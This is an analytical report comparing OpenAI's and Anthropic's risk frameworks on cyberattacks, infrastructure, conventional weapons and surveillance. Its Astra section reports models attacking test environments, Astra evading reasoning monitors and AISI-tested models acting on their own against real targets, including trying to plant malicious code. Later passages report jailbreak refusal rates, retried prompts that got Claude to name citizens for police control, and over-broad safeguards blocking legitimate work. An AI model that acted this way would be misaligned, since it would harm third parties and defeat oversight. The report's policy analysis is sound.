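GPT-6 Astra is the first model to reach this level. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical rating (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026) and confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the model might have seen some answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious browser flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used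 two previously unreported flaws.

Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra can attack ordinary software, but weaker evidence that it can attack infrastructure, because none of the tests OpenAI described in its announcement involved industrial equipment. A browser flaw might get an intruder into a utility's office network, but the intruder would still have to reach the machinery and know what to do with it.

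### The safeguards on Astra

After its two-week pause in August, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls. It restarted a large training run for future versions on 28 August, four days before it made the Critical rating official. It released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI says the new protections sufficiently minimise the risk, but outsiders cannot check this claim against a standard because OpenAI had not published one in advance for safeguards on a Critical model.

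Some of the protections target people who misuse the model. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and later investigation are left to catch the requests that the model doesn't refuse. For accounts that look risky, Astra refuses a wider range of requests and OpenAI looks for signs of abuse across separate conversations. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive work.

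Other protections target harmful actions by the model itself, a risk that the Hugging Face attack had shown to be real. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, admits that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and can sometimes evade these monitors when testers instruct it to.

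Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its safeguards may wrongly flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. When this happens to customers who use the model through their own software, the task stops. This could be a particular problem for utilities, because an engineer checking a plant's defences may ask the same questions as an intruder, and a small water company may have nobody with the time to apply for special access.

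### Why Anthropic has no cyber threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (8 July 2026) has no threshold for cyberattacks, and none of the earlier updates listed on Anthropic's policy page added one.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic explains how it chooses which threats to prioritise. It believes that concentrating on a few risks will produce better safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin". It looks for threats that are both likely and potentially very damaging, and in which AI clearly adds to the danger from other technology. It gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. It also considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether people would have enough warning of a threat to respond.

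These are general reasons for keeping the list short, and they don't explain why cyberattacks aren't on it. In the same appendix, Anthropic gives cyberattacks as an example of a risk it handles outside the policy. Its threat intelligence researchers monitor how attackers use AI so that the company can develop defences.

The criterion about past attacks most strongly supports leaving cyber out. Cyberattacks on infrastructure have disrupted services far more often than they have killed people. They also tend to give some warning, since small attacks happen constantly and a developer can see if they are getting worse.

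But Anthropic writes in its September 2026 misuse report that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", because AI has closed much of the gap in labour and tools between state-backed teams and individuals. If that is right, the historical record is a poor guide to future attacks.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report also omits cyber risks. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a commentary on that report, lists three threat models, none of them cyber. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls excluding cyber risks "odd, even now". He understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks developers have to deal with them in practice. The argument fits Anthropic's idea of catastrophe, since a blackout in one city would hardly destabilise global systems, though a long blackout across several countries might.

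Anthropic's recommendations to governments are harder to reconcile with this argument. In a proposed framework for regulating frontier developers, Anthropic names offensive cyber operations as one of four priority catastrophic risks, alongside biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Its leaders also signed an open letter on 27 August with leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that the letter's more than 100 signatories warned of sophisticated attacks on institutions such as hospitals.

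Anthropic's behaviour also suggests it takes the danger seriously. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, calls cyber the biggest driver of change in it, even though the report has no chapter on the subject. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic found the model to be a major advance in offensive hacking. The company held it back from general release and launched Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software. It later released Fable 5, the same underlying model with broader blocking classifiers, while Mythos 5 remains available by invitation only. Anthropic is also moving towards keeping customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models, because the individual requests in a hacking campaign can look harmless until someone reads them together.

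The blogger thinks that invitation-only access achieves little because anyone can already get equally capable models, such as GLM 5.3, but gives no test results to support the comparison. A clearer weakness is that Anthropic hasn't promised to keep the restriction. Its policy requires it to maintain the protections it describes in a Risk Report or report noteworthy changes to them. Anthropic could therefore open Mythos 5 to everyone and explain the decision afterwards without breaking any cyber commitment in the policy.

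### Recorded intrusions

The best-documented case is an intrusion at a water and drainage utility serving metropolitan Monterrey, Mexico. It was part of a larger campaign that an unidentified attacker ran against Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. The security company Gambit recovered a large amount of material from the campaign and found substantial evidence that the attacker had used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the work. Gambit then asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to examine the attack on the utility.

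Dragos' *AI in the Breach* analyses more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Claude planned the intrusion and wrote and improved the tools, including one program of 17,000 lines. The GPT models processed the stolen information and produced reports in Spanish. After the attacker got into the office network in January, Claude surveyed it and found a server that connected it to the industrial systems. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. Claude recognised the server as a valuable target without being told what it was for, and tried to get in. These attempts failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the industrial systems.

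Dragos concluded that the attack relied on well-known techniques and that AI mainly made it faster, cutting tool-building from days or weeks to hours. It also concluded that current models don't give attackers new abilities specific to industrial systems. Dragos says some public discussion of autonomous AI attacks on infrastructure has amplified "fear and hype", which is more credible because the company sells industrial security and has a commercial interest in making utilities worry.

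Anthropic's September report includes two relevant cases, both with less evidence of danger to infrastructure. In one, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into an energy company. They claimed they could remotely control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic doesn't confirm this. If the claim is true, the danger depends on how many chargers they could control. Ten thousand chargers drawing 7 kilowatts each would use 70 megawatts, which is a lot for a local network but little for a national grid.

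In the other case, Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, used Claude to run a hacking programme against about fifty organisations. The targets included energy and healthcare organisations, but the breaches Anthropic describes were at an education company, a retailer and a government agency.

None of these accounts shows that an AI-assisted intruder damaged equipment or interrupted a service. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, so the attackers it caught used less capable ones. Its restrictions may have kept attackers away from the strongest models, or the attackers may not have needed those models.

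### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studies how far AI agents get through multi-step attacks. It does some of this work on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice attacks. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes AISI thanking the company for designing and building ranges for this research. For infrastructure, the most useful results come from ranges that include industrial controllers and a simulated physical process. A model's success on an office network shows it can spread between computers, which is only the first part of an attack on a power station.

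AISI has also tested models on the live internet. According to the security blogger's account of Anthropic's August report, AISI removed the normal safeguards and ran a single challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July. In ten of those runs, or about 8%, a model acted on its own against real targets. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, the model picked the wrong target and tried to slip malicious code into an open-source software project.

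Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", mainly because of these results. That rating covers only what a model might do on its own initiative, and Anthropic has no equivalent rating for people misusing the model's hacking skills.

### What a threshold for software flaws misses

OpenAI's threshold measures a model's ability to find and exploit flaws. This is sensible because those skills work against many targets, but attacks on infrastructure also depend on things the threshold doesn't measure.

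One is choosing a target. In Monterrey, Claude's most worrying contribution was identifying an ordinary-looking server as a route to a city's water system. This takes general knowledge and some reading, so a model could be excellent at it and still score badly on ExploitBench. A developer could test for it by giving a model a simulated company network and recording whether it seeks out the industrial equipment, avoids it or warns somebody.

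The threshold also doesn't cover physical consequences. A model might be able to hack into a power station but not to cause a lasting blackout, in which case its hacking scores would overstate the danger. An attacker who already has access, perhaps as an employee, might need help only with the engineering, and a hacking test would not measure that help. The relevant knowledge is closer to chemical or electrical engineering than to computer security, and neither company has a threshold for it.

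The threshold also depends on systems being "hardened", and many utilities' systems are not. Dragos found that the AI-assisted intrusions it has observed exploit familiar weaknesses such as poor passwords and badly protected links to industrial systems. Exploiting these weaknesses doesn't require a Critical model, and may not require a High one. OpenAI first deployed a model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, a month after the attacker entered the Monterrey utility's network. The GPT models available at the time of the break-in were therefore all below the level at which OpenAI requires its stronger safeguards.

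OpenAI could reply that the attack failed and that a lower threshold would burden millions of legitimate users to stop intrusions that better passwords would prevent. This argument is persuasive for a single small utility, but less so if cheap models let one person try to break into hundreds at once, because the attacker would need only a few to have neglected their defences.

### Infrastructure against the five criteria

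Infrastructure attacks meet OpenAI's criteria for a Tracked Category better than fraud or persuasion do. They are plausible, since an AI-assisted attacker tried to enter industrial systems in Monterrey. The harm is also instantaneous, because losing power or water affects people immediately.

Severity depends on how long the attack lasts. Suppose a blackout stopped all economic activity in a region that produces $8 billion of goods and services a day, roughly a tenth of US output. Losses would reach OpenAI's minimum of $200 billion after 25 days, and the $1 billion threshold in its legal framework after three hours, if lost output counts as a loss there. Most attacks would end long before 25 days, but one plausible case that lasts that long is enough. A long blackout could also kill thousands of people.

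It is less clear that AI makes the danger net new. States could attack infrastructure before 2021, and Dragos has so far seen no new industrial techniques in AI-assisted attacks. But if a model helps someone with no knowledge of industrial systems find and attack them, that person would probably count as a new kind of actor.

Measurement is the weakest point, because every plant is different and a simulation can't fully reproduce how operators would respond. But developers can measure hacking skill well, and they can build industrial test ranges without endangering anyone. The remaining limits hamper testing less than secrecy hampers tests for nuclear weapons.

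### Grades for cyber capability and for infrastructure

The grades are based on version 2 of OpenAI's framework, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, and both companies' practice up to September 2026. "Through cyber" means that the safeguards cover infrastructure attacks only as a kind of cyberattack.

| Question | OpenAI, cyber capability | OpenAI, infrastructure | Anthropic, cyber capability | Anthropic, infrastructure |
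|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Part | Part | Part | Part |
| Capability threshold | Full | Part, through cyber | None | None |
| Evaluation before release | Full | None required | Part, on past practice | None required |
| Required safeguard | Part | Part, through cyber | None | None |
| Test of the safeguard | Full | Part, through cyber | None required | None required |
| Release condition | Full | Part, through cyber | Part, on past practice | Part, through cyber |
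| Monitoring and public reporting | Full | At least part | Full | Part |

OpenAI covers cyber capability almost as well as it covers biological weapons. It loses one mark on the threat model because it warns of "catastrophe" without estimating the toll, and another because it doesn't specify what form the required safeguards must take. Anthropic's written policy covers cyber capability thinly, but its practice is considerably better, since it tested Mythos 5, held it back and still restricts it.

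OpenAI's safeguards partly cover attacks on infrastructure, while Anthropic's coverage is thin. OpenAI would have to apply its cyber safeguards to a model that could break into a well-defended power station, and Anthropic has no equivalent rule. Neither company has a rule for a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at finding badly defended water plants.

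## Explosives, firearms, drones and other conventional weapons

Conventional weapons harm people with bullets, blast, fragments or fire. They include firearms, bombs, missiles and armed drones, and Anthropic also counts the software that aims and controls them. Weapons of mass destruction are biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear. A disease can spread beyond the people first exposed, and a single nuclear warhead can destroy a city. Killing more people with conventional weapons, by contrast, usually takes more weapons or more attackers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has set a capability threshold for conventional weapons.

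A lone attacker might ask a chatbot for help with a shooting or a bombing. An armed group or an arms company might use a model in place of engineers it can't hire. A state might build a model into a weapon system, usually with the developer's agreement. Refusals and bans can work against attackers and illicit weapons programmes, but they do little against a state that has a contract with the developer.

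### What Anthropic's usage policy forbids

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits customers from using Claude to develop, produce, design or test weapons, write the software that operates them, arm drones, or get around export controls. A separate section forbids helping with any act of violence, which covers an attacker who already has a gun and wants help only with the plan. Because the policy restricts uses rather than industries, arms manufacturers can still be customers and could presumably use Claude for work such as payroll.

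Anthropic has changed its wording on explosives twice since 2024. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June of that year, banned producing or designing weapons and explosives in general. Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns* compares that text with its successor, which named "high-yield explosives" alongside biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic (2025) announced the successor in August, and it took effect on 15 September. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, no longer uses that phrase and refers instead to "explosive or improvised explosive devices" of any size.

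The 2025 wording probably didn't forbid much that was previously allowed, but it put large explosives in the same clause as weapons of mass destruction. The 2026 wording puts small ones there too. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of that year's changes as clarifications, based partly on weapons work the company had caught customers doing. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* (2026) lists guidance software, weapon components and the arming of drones among the uses the policy now explicitly covers.

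Anthropic also said in September 2026 that it had recently launched classifiers to detect and block requests about high-yield explosives and weapons development. If the classifiers follow that description closely, they may be narrower than the current rule, since a bomb that kills ten people needn't be high-yield. Anthropic expects the classifiers to make mistakes because the same engineering has civilian uses.

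The company can relax its restrictions by contract for government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. It has refused to allow its models to be used in weapons that select and engage targets without human supervision, one of the limits at issue in its dispute with the US Defense Department. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who studies autonomous weapons, told Scientific American that he worries more about systems just outside that definition, such as Israeli systems that reportedly use AI to produce huge lists of targets for a human to approve. A developer that sells a model for such work has agreed to the use, so its safeguards against misuse are a poor guide to the danger.

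### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 in British Columbia. The victims were the shooter's mother and half-brother, five students and an education assistant. The suspect, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, died of an apparently self-inflicted wound. OpenAI had closed Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

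The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) sets out the plaintiffs' version of events at OpenAI. In June 2025 an automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's account for "gun violence activity and attack planning". A safety team reviewed the conversations and recommended telling the police, but company leaders overruled it and deactivated the account. Van Rootselaar then opened another one. The plaintiffs claim that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was responsible for the decision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, says Lehane had no part in it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has apologised to the town for the failure to alert police.

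The public knows much less about what ChatGPT told the shooter. *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes the flagged conversations as discussions of gun-violence scenarios. *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026) repeats the claim that the shooter used the chatbot to prepare the attack. A lawyer for the plaintiffs contrasts this use with a Google search for where to buy a gun, saying that ChatGPT was "helping plan murders".

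OpenAI gave the chat logs to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the shooting. The company refused to show them to the provincial government, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. Without the logs, outsiders can't tell whether ChatGPT supplied anything that a search engine wouldn't have. The case is therefore weak evidence of uplift, but it is good evidence that a developer can detect a danger and still fail to prevent it.

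British Columbia's lawsuit also alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the shooter's violent thoughts. If true, this would matter even if the information in the conversations was easy to find elsewhere. Uplift doesn't capture whether a model makes someone more willing to act. Many people who could carry out a shooting never will, so encouragement could be more dangerous here than information.

The province partly blames OpenAI's Model Spec. According to the complaint, the guidelines told ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users about their purpose before deciding whether to refuse. The model had to refuse if a user revealed an illicit purpose. The complaint adds that OpenAI introduced an explicit "red line" against violence only in December 2025, six months after it flagged the account. But OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't follow the guidelines perfectly, so the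 Model Spec is only a rough guide to how ChatGPT behaved.

### When a developer should tell the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's rule was to contact police about a "credible and imminent" threat. The company's leaders decided this case didn't meet that standard, although the complaint says the reviewers had found a credible risk. OpenAI also cited the user's privacy. Its privacy policy for Canada already allowed it to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public, but didn't require it.

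The word "imminent" may have mattered more than "credible". The attack came eight months after the flag, so it probably wasn't imminent when the reviewers saw the conversations. A chatbot company may see a plan while it is still vague, when police have the most time to intervene, but it loses much of that advantage if it reports only imminent attacks.

Under a looser rule, developers would also report more harmless people to the police. Suppose one in every 1,000 users flagged for discussing gun violence is planning an attack. If reviewers recognise nine in ten real attackers and wrongly suspect one in a hundred of the others, they will refer about eleven harmless people to the police for each attacker. Some will be novelists, and others will be distressed people who may stop confiding in anyone. That may be acceptable when lives are at stake, but a developer should estimate its own error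 rates before it sets the rule.

Closing the account neither kept the user from returning nor warned anyone who could have stopped the attack. This could also happen under Anthropic's written policy, which commits the company to reporting child sexual abuse and children at imminent risk of it to the authorities, but not planned shootings or bombings. Anthropic shares some weapons cases with the authorities at its discretion.

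Governments may decide the matter for the companies. Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, has asked Canada's federal government to amend the Criminal Code so that AI companies can be held accountable for crimes arising from their technology. Her province has also filed a lawsuit asking the court to order changes to ChatGPT.

### Six weapons cases

In the conventional-weapons cases in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, most of the users appear to have been professionals, and some were probably working for a state.

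| Actor | Use of Claude | How far the work got |
|---|---|---|
| A weapons cell in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | A test launch, which apparently failed |
| A China-based actor, probably tied to a defence manufacturer | A specification and proposal for an anti-torpedo system | A proposal of more than 200 pages |
| Probable freelancers in Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Simulations, with some code loaded onto real circuit boards |
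| A China-based defence researcher | Software for planning attacks on air defences | Twelve versions, with targets in Taiwan added partway through |
| A procurement manager in Moscow | Buying goods with military and civilian uses through third countries | Tender documents and requests for quotes, plus an order described as shipped |
| A China-based defence intelligence writer | Research on foreign directed-energy weapons and their suppliers | Briefings for senior officials |

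In the four development cases (the first four rows), Anthropic found that the actors already had the expertise and access to the hardware. Claude mainly saved them labour, which is real help but less than giving amateurs the skills to engineer missiles. The Yemeni cell used separate copies of Claude to write code, do research and review the code. When its rocket test failed, the cell returned within hours to ask Claude why.

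The Russian drone project comes closest to the weapons that Anthropic refuses to let governments build with Claude. Its designers wanted the drones to choose their own targets, including people, and attack without human approval. Anthropic judges that the designers were a small freelance team, not a state body, and it could not verify their claims of government funding. If freelancers are attempting this, the limits in a developer's government contracts address only part of the problem.

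Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the Yemeni cell's requests but missed others because the cell hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions. Eight of the nine accounts linked to the Russian group did only ordinary freelance work. The procurement case was even harder to detect, since asking a supplier for a price is routine.

Bans also had limits. By the time Anthropic acted, the Yemeni cell had built simulation tools that worked without Claude, and the researcher planning attacks on air defences was already running another model on an internal network. None of these case reports describes a finished weapon in use. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common such work is.

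### Tests of weapons engineering

Anthropic also tested these skills in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), published at about the same time. Four Anthropic models and Kimi K3, an open-weights model that anyone can download and run, wrote control software for a small simulated drone. Each model had a fixed number of launches in which to try its code and revise it based on the results. The first test was to hit a vehicle in nine progressively harder settings.

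| Model | Hits on a parked, clearly visible vehicle | Hits on the same kind of vehicle at road speed | Hits across all nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

Each model had 540 launches, or 60 per setting, but each set of 60 came from only five attempts at writing the software, so one good or bad program could move a score considerably. The ranking on the easy settings is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. No model consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys.

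Dropping a weight on a stationary target was much easier, and every model got within five metres on at least 83% of flights. When the target moved unpredictably in gusty wind, only Opus 5 succeeded with any regularity, on 28% of flights. In a third test, the models had to fly a route with unreliable satellite navigation. Opus 5 finished within five metres of the destination on about a third of flights when the signal dropped out, and no model succeeded in the hardest setting.

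Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 in most of these tests, but Mythos 5 is the one Anthropic limits to invited users because of its hacking ability. Access rules based on hacking skill can therefore miss the model that is best at weapons engineering.

Anthropic acknowledges that the results don't measure uplift. The simulations also leave out materials, manufacturing and unreliable hardware, all of which make real weapons harder to build. But the models worked alone, without the internet or a human partner, so a competent engineer using one would probably do better, and Anthropic treats the scores as a lower bound.

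### Weapons research in Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists weapons development as a possible threat to international security under its automated-research threshold. But the company tests only AI research "for now", partly because it finds AI research easier to assess.

The September tests weaken the argument about ease of assessment. Two months after the policy took effect, Anthropic had working weapons-engineering tests that could distinguish strong models from weak ones. The tests were still far from the threshold, which concerns models that can replace or dramatically speed up large, top-tier research teams, a much bigger job than writing software for one small drone.

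Anthropic's definition of the threshold is a bigger obstacle than the lack of tests. A model that transformed missile design would stay below the threshold unless it could also replace Anthropic's own researchers or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards, and weapons engineering would be an obvious candidate for one.

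### Conventional weapons against the five criteria

Attacks by individuals fall far short of OpenAI's severity criterion. "Thousands" of deaths or grave injuries means at least 2,000, and the Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people. Even a bombing that killed 60 people, a national tragedy in most countries, would reach only 3% of that minimum. The criterion can also be met by economic damage of at least $200 billion. According to British Columbia's complaint, the federal and provincial governments have committed $200 million to new construction in Tumbler Ridge, about a thousandth of that amount.

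Many small attacks could in theory add up, but each would count only to the extent that a model contributed to it, and outsiders can't establish that extent even for Tumbler Ridge. Attacks by lone individuals also don't easily meet the net-new criterion, because people carried out shootings and bombings long before chatbots existed.

The potential harm from weapons development is more severe. One of the Yemeni cell's projects was a missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and software for defeating Taiwan's air defences could contribute to a war that killed many thousands. The route to harm is also plausible, since people have already tried to use models for this work, and the effects of a strike are immediate. Testing is imperfect but clearly feasible.

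The main objection is that AI doesn't make weapons development newly possible. States built missiles and attacked air defences without it, and the actors Anthropic caught mostly had the necessary skills already. The case for concern would be stronger if AI let a small group without engineers build precise weapons, but neither the misuse reports nor the drone tests show this. A trial could safely test it by giving novices the simulated drone task and letting half of them use a model.

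On current evidence, lone attacks clearly fall outside OpenAI's rule, and weapons development probably does too. The conclusion about weapons development could change if developers filled a gap in the evidence.

### Grades by developer

The grades cover lone attackers and weapons development, but not uses that a developer has approved for a state. They are based on version 2 of OpenAI's framework, version 3.4 of Anthropic's, and the practice described above.

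| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | None in its framework | Part |
| Capability threshold | None | None, though the policy names weapons development |
| Evaluation before release | None required | Part, on past practice |
| Required safeguard | None | None |
| Test of the safeguard | None required | None required |
| Release condition | None | None |
| Monitoring and public reporting | At least part | Full |

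Anthropic and OpenAI both have thin coverage of conventional weapons. Anthropic gets partial credit for its threat model, which describes the actors and their methods but not how much harm they would likely cause. It also gets partial credit for its drone tests, because it hasn't committed to repeating them before a release. Its classifiers get no credit under required safeguards, because Anthropic could switch them off without violating its framework. OpenAI gets credit for monitoring because its systems flagged the Tumbler Ridge account, although the company didn't pass on the warning.

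## Surveillance and repression

Governments have long been able to collect more information about people than they could read. Someone has to go through the intercepted calls, chat logs and social media posts, translate them, and work out which accounts belong to the same person. The cost of that labour used to limit how many people an agency could watch closely. A language model can do all of this work cheaply. The surveillance section of Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes an Iranian unit that analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts. At ten seconds a tweet, one analyst would have needed about eleven working weeks just to read them.

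Spyware and intelligence vendors build and sell surveillance tools, mostly to governments. State agencies use their own staff or contractors to watch critics at home or in exile. A developer can ban vendors and agencies when it catches them misusing its service. It has much less power over a lawful government customer, because it has agreed to supply the model and may be unable to see how the customer uses it.

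### Cases from China, Iran and Mali

| Operator, as Anthropic identified it | People watched | Use of Claude |
|---|---|---|
| S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor | Social media users in Iran and the Gulf | Sorting people by location, social group and politics |
| A possible contractor for Chinese state security | Uyghurs in Syria and Uyghur journalists abroad | Profiling potential informants and writing to them in Syrian Arabic |
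| A Chinese religious-affairs intelligence desk | Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | Dossiers that listed each target's exploitable weaknesses |
| Chinese municipal police and state security | Petitioners, Hong Kong democrats and exiled activists | Daily reports, and details of protest venues abroad |
| A probable contractor for Chinese officials | Dissidents, minorities and foreign media | Scoring news and posts by political sensitivity |
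| Two Iranian security units | Iranians at home and abroad | Building tools to harvest identities, and analysing tweets |
| An Iran-linked hacker | Hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora | Automated profiling from public sources |
| A consultant to Mali's state intelligence service | Users of about 25 million SIM cards | Engineering a national interception platform |

The Malian platform, Lakana 360, has the widest reach. It covers all three of the country's mobile operators and collects call records, texts and voice calls. It also recognises a speaker across different SIM cards and flags people who use encryption. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some surveillance records, but the consultant had Claude remove the platform's check for a court order, so it can produce a dossier on any phone number without one.

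Anthropic banned the consultant, but the platform still works because the intelligence service runs it on its own machines with local models. Claude designed and wrote software but never analysed the dossiers, and much of its work probably looked like ordinary telecoms engineering.

Claude's refusals had a similar gap. It refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but accepted many of their requests for surveillance software. In the Syrian operation, it declined to help with covert interrogation but drafted the recruitment messages. In one Chinese case, it refused to write a report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest. When the user tried again, it produced guidance naming ten private citizens for police "control". Refusals seem to depend heavily on how openly users state their purpose. One Chinese state security bureau included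 a suitable prompt in a staff manual.

Anthropic doesn't trace any arrest or disappearance to Claude's output. It has high confidence that the Iranian units belonged to the security forces, but low confidence that a contractor ran the Syrian operation.

In a related case from OpenAI's February 2026 report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement sought help with a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* describes the wider programme as a state-linked harassment effort. According to the user's status reports, the programme had thousands of fake accounts and was active on more than 300 foreign platforms. These figures may be inflated, since the user was presumably writing for superiors. OpenAI learned of the programme's scale only because the user gave ChatGPT the reports.

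In another case from the same report, accounts probably based in China used ChatGPT to draft consulting invitations to US state officials and policy professionals, and to ask about federal offices and their staff. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone accepted the invitations.

### Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the terms for the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The usage policy that applied to the department was looser than the commercial one and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but those two limits did not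 protect foreigners from mass surveillance.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to the radio station WFMD.

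A ban on mass surveillance could still matter where it is already illegal, because an agency may lawfully hold records on millions of people and lack only the staff to read them. If a model could read each person's file for 1.5 cents, the cost of one of Squire's simulated scam conversations, reading files on 10 million people would cost $150,000. The agency could then watch a whole population without collecting anything new, and a law about collection might not stop it.

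On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

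Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic brought challenges in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans, but noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought the law depended on what the company did, not why. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, as saying that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront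 enforcement of restrictions".

The case is still open. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

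For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. The ruling doesn't stop other federal agencies from using it. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said on 20 November that Anthropic was still a risk because its terms rule out weapons development and battlefield management (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). His complaint covers much more than the two limits over which negotiations broke down.

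### Where the two limits came from

Both limits came from Anthropic's usage policy and its contract negotiations rather than its safety framework. Version 3.4 of that framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has no threshold for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Lin called the usage policy for defence work "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic can't enforce it by technical means or see the department's prompts. The government version of Claude records risk scores, but Anthropic has no access to them.

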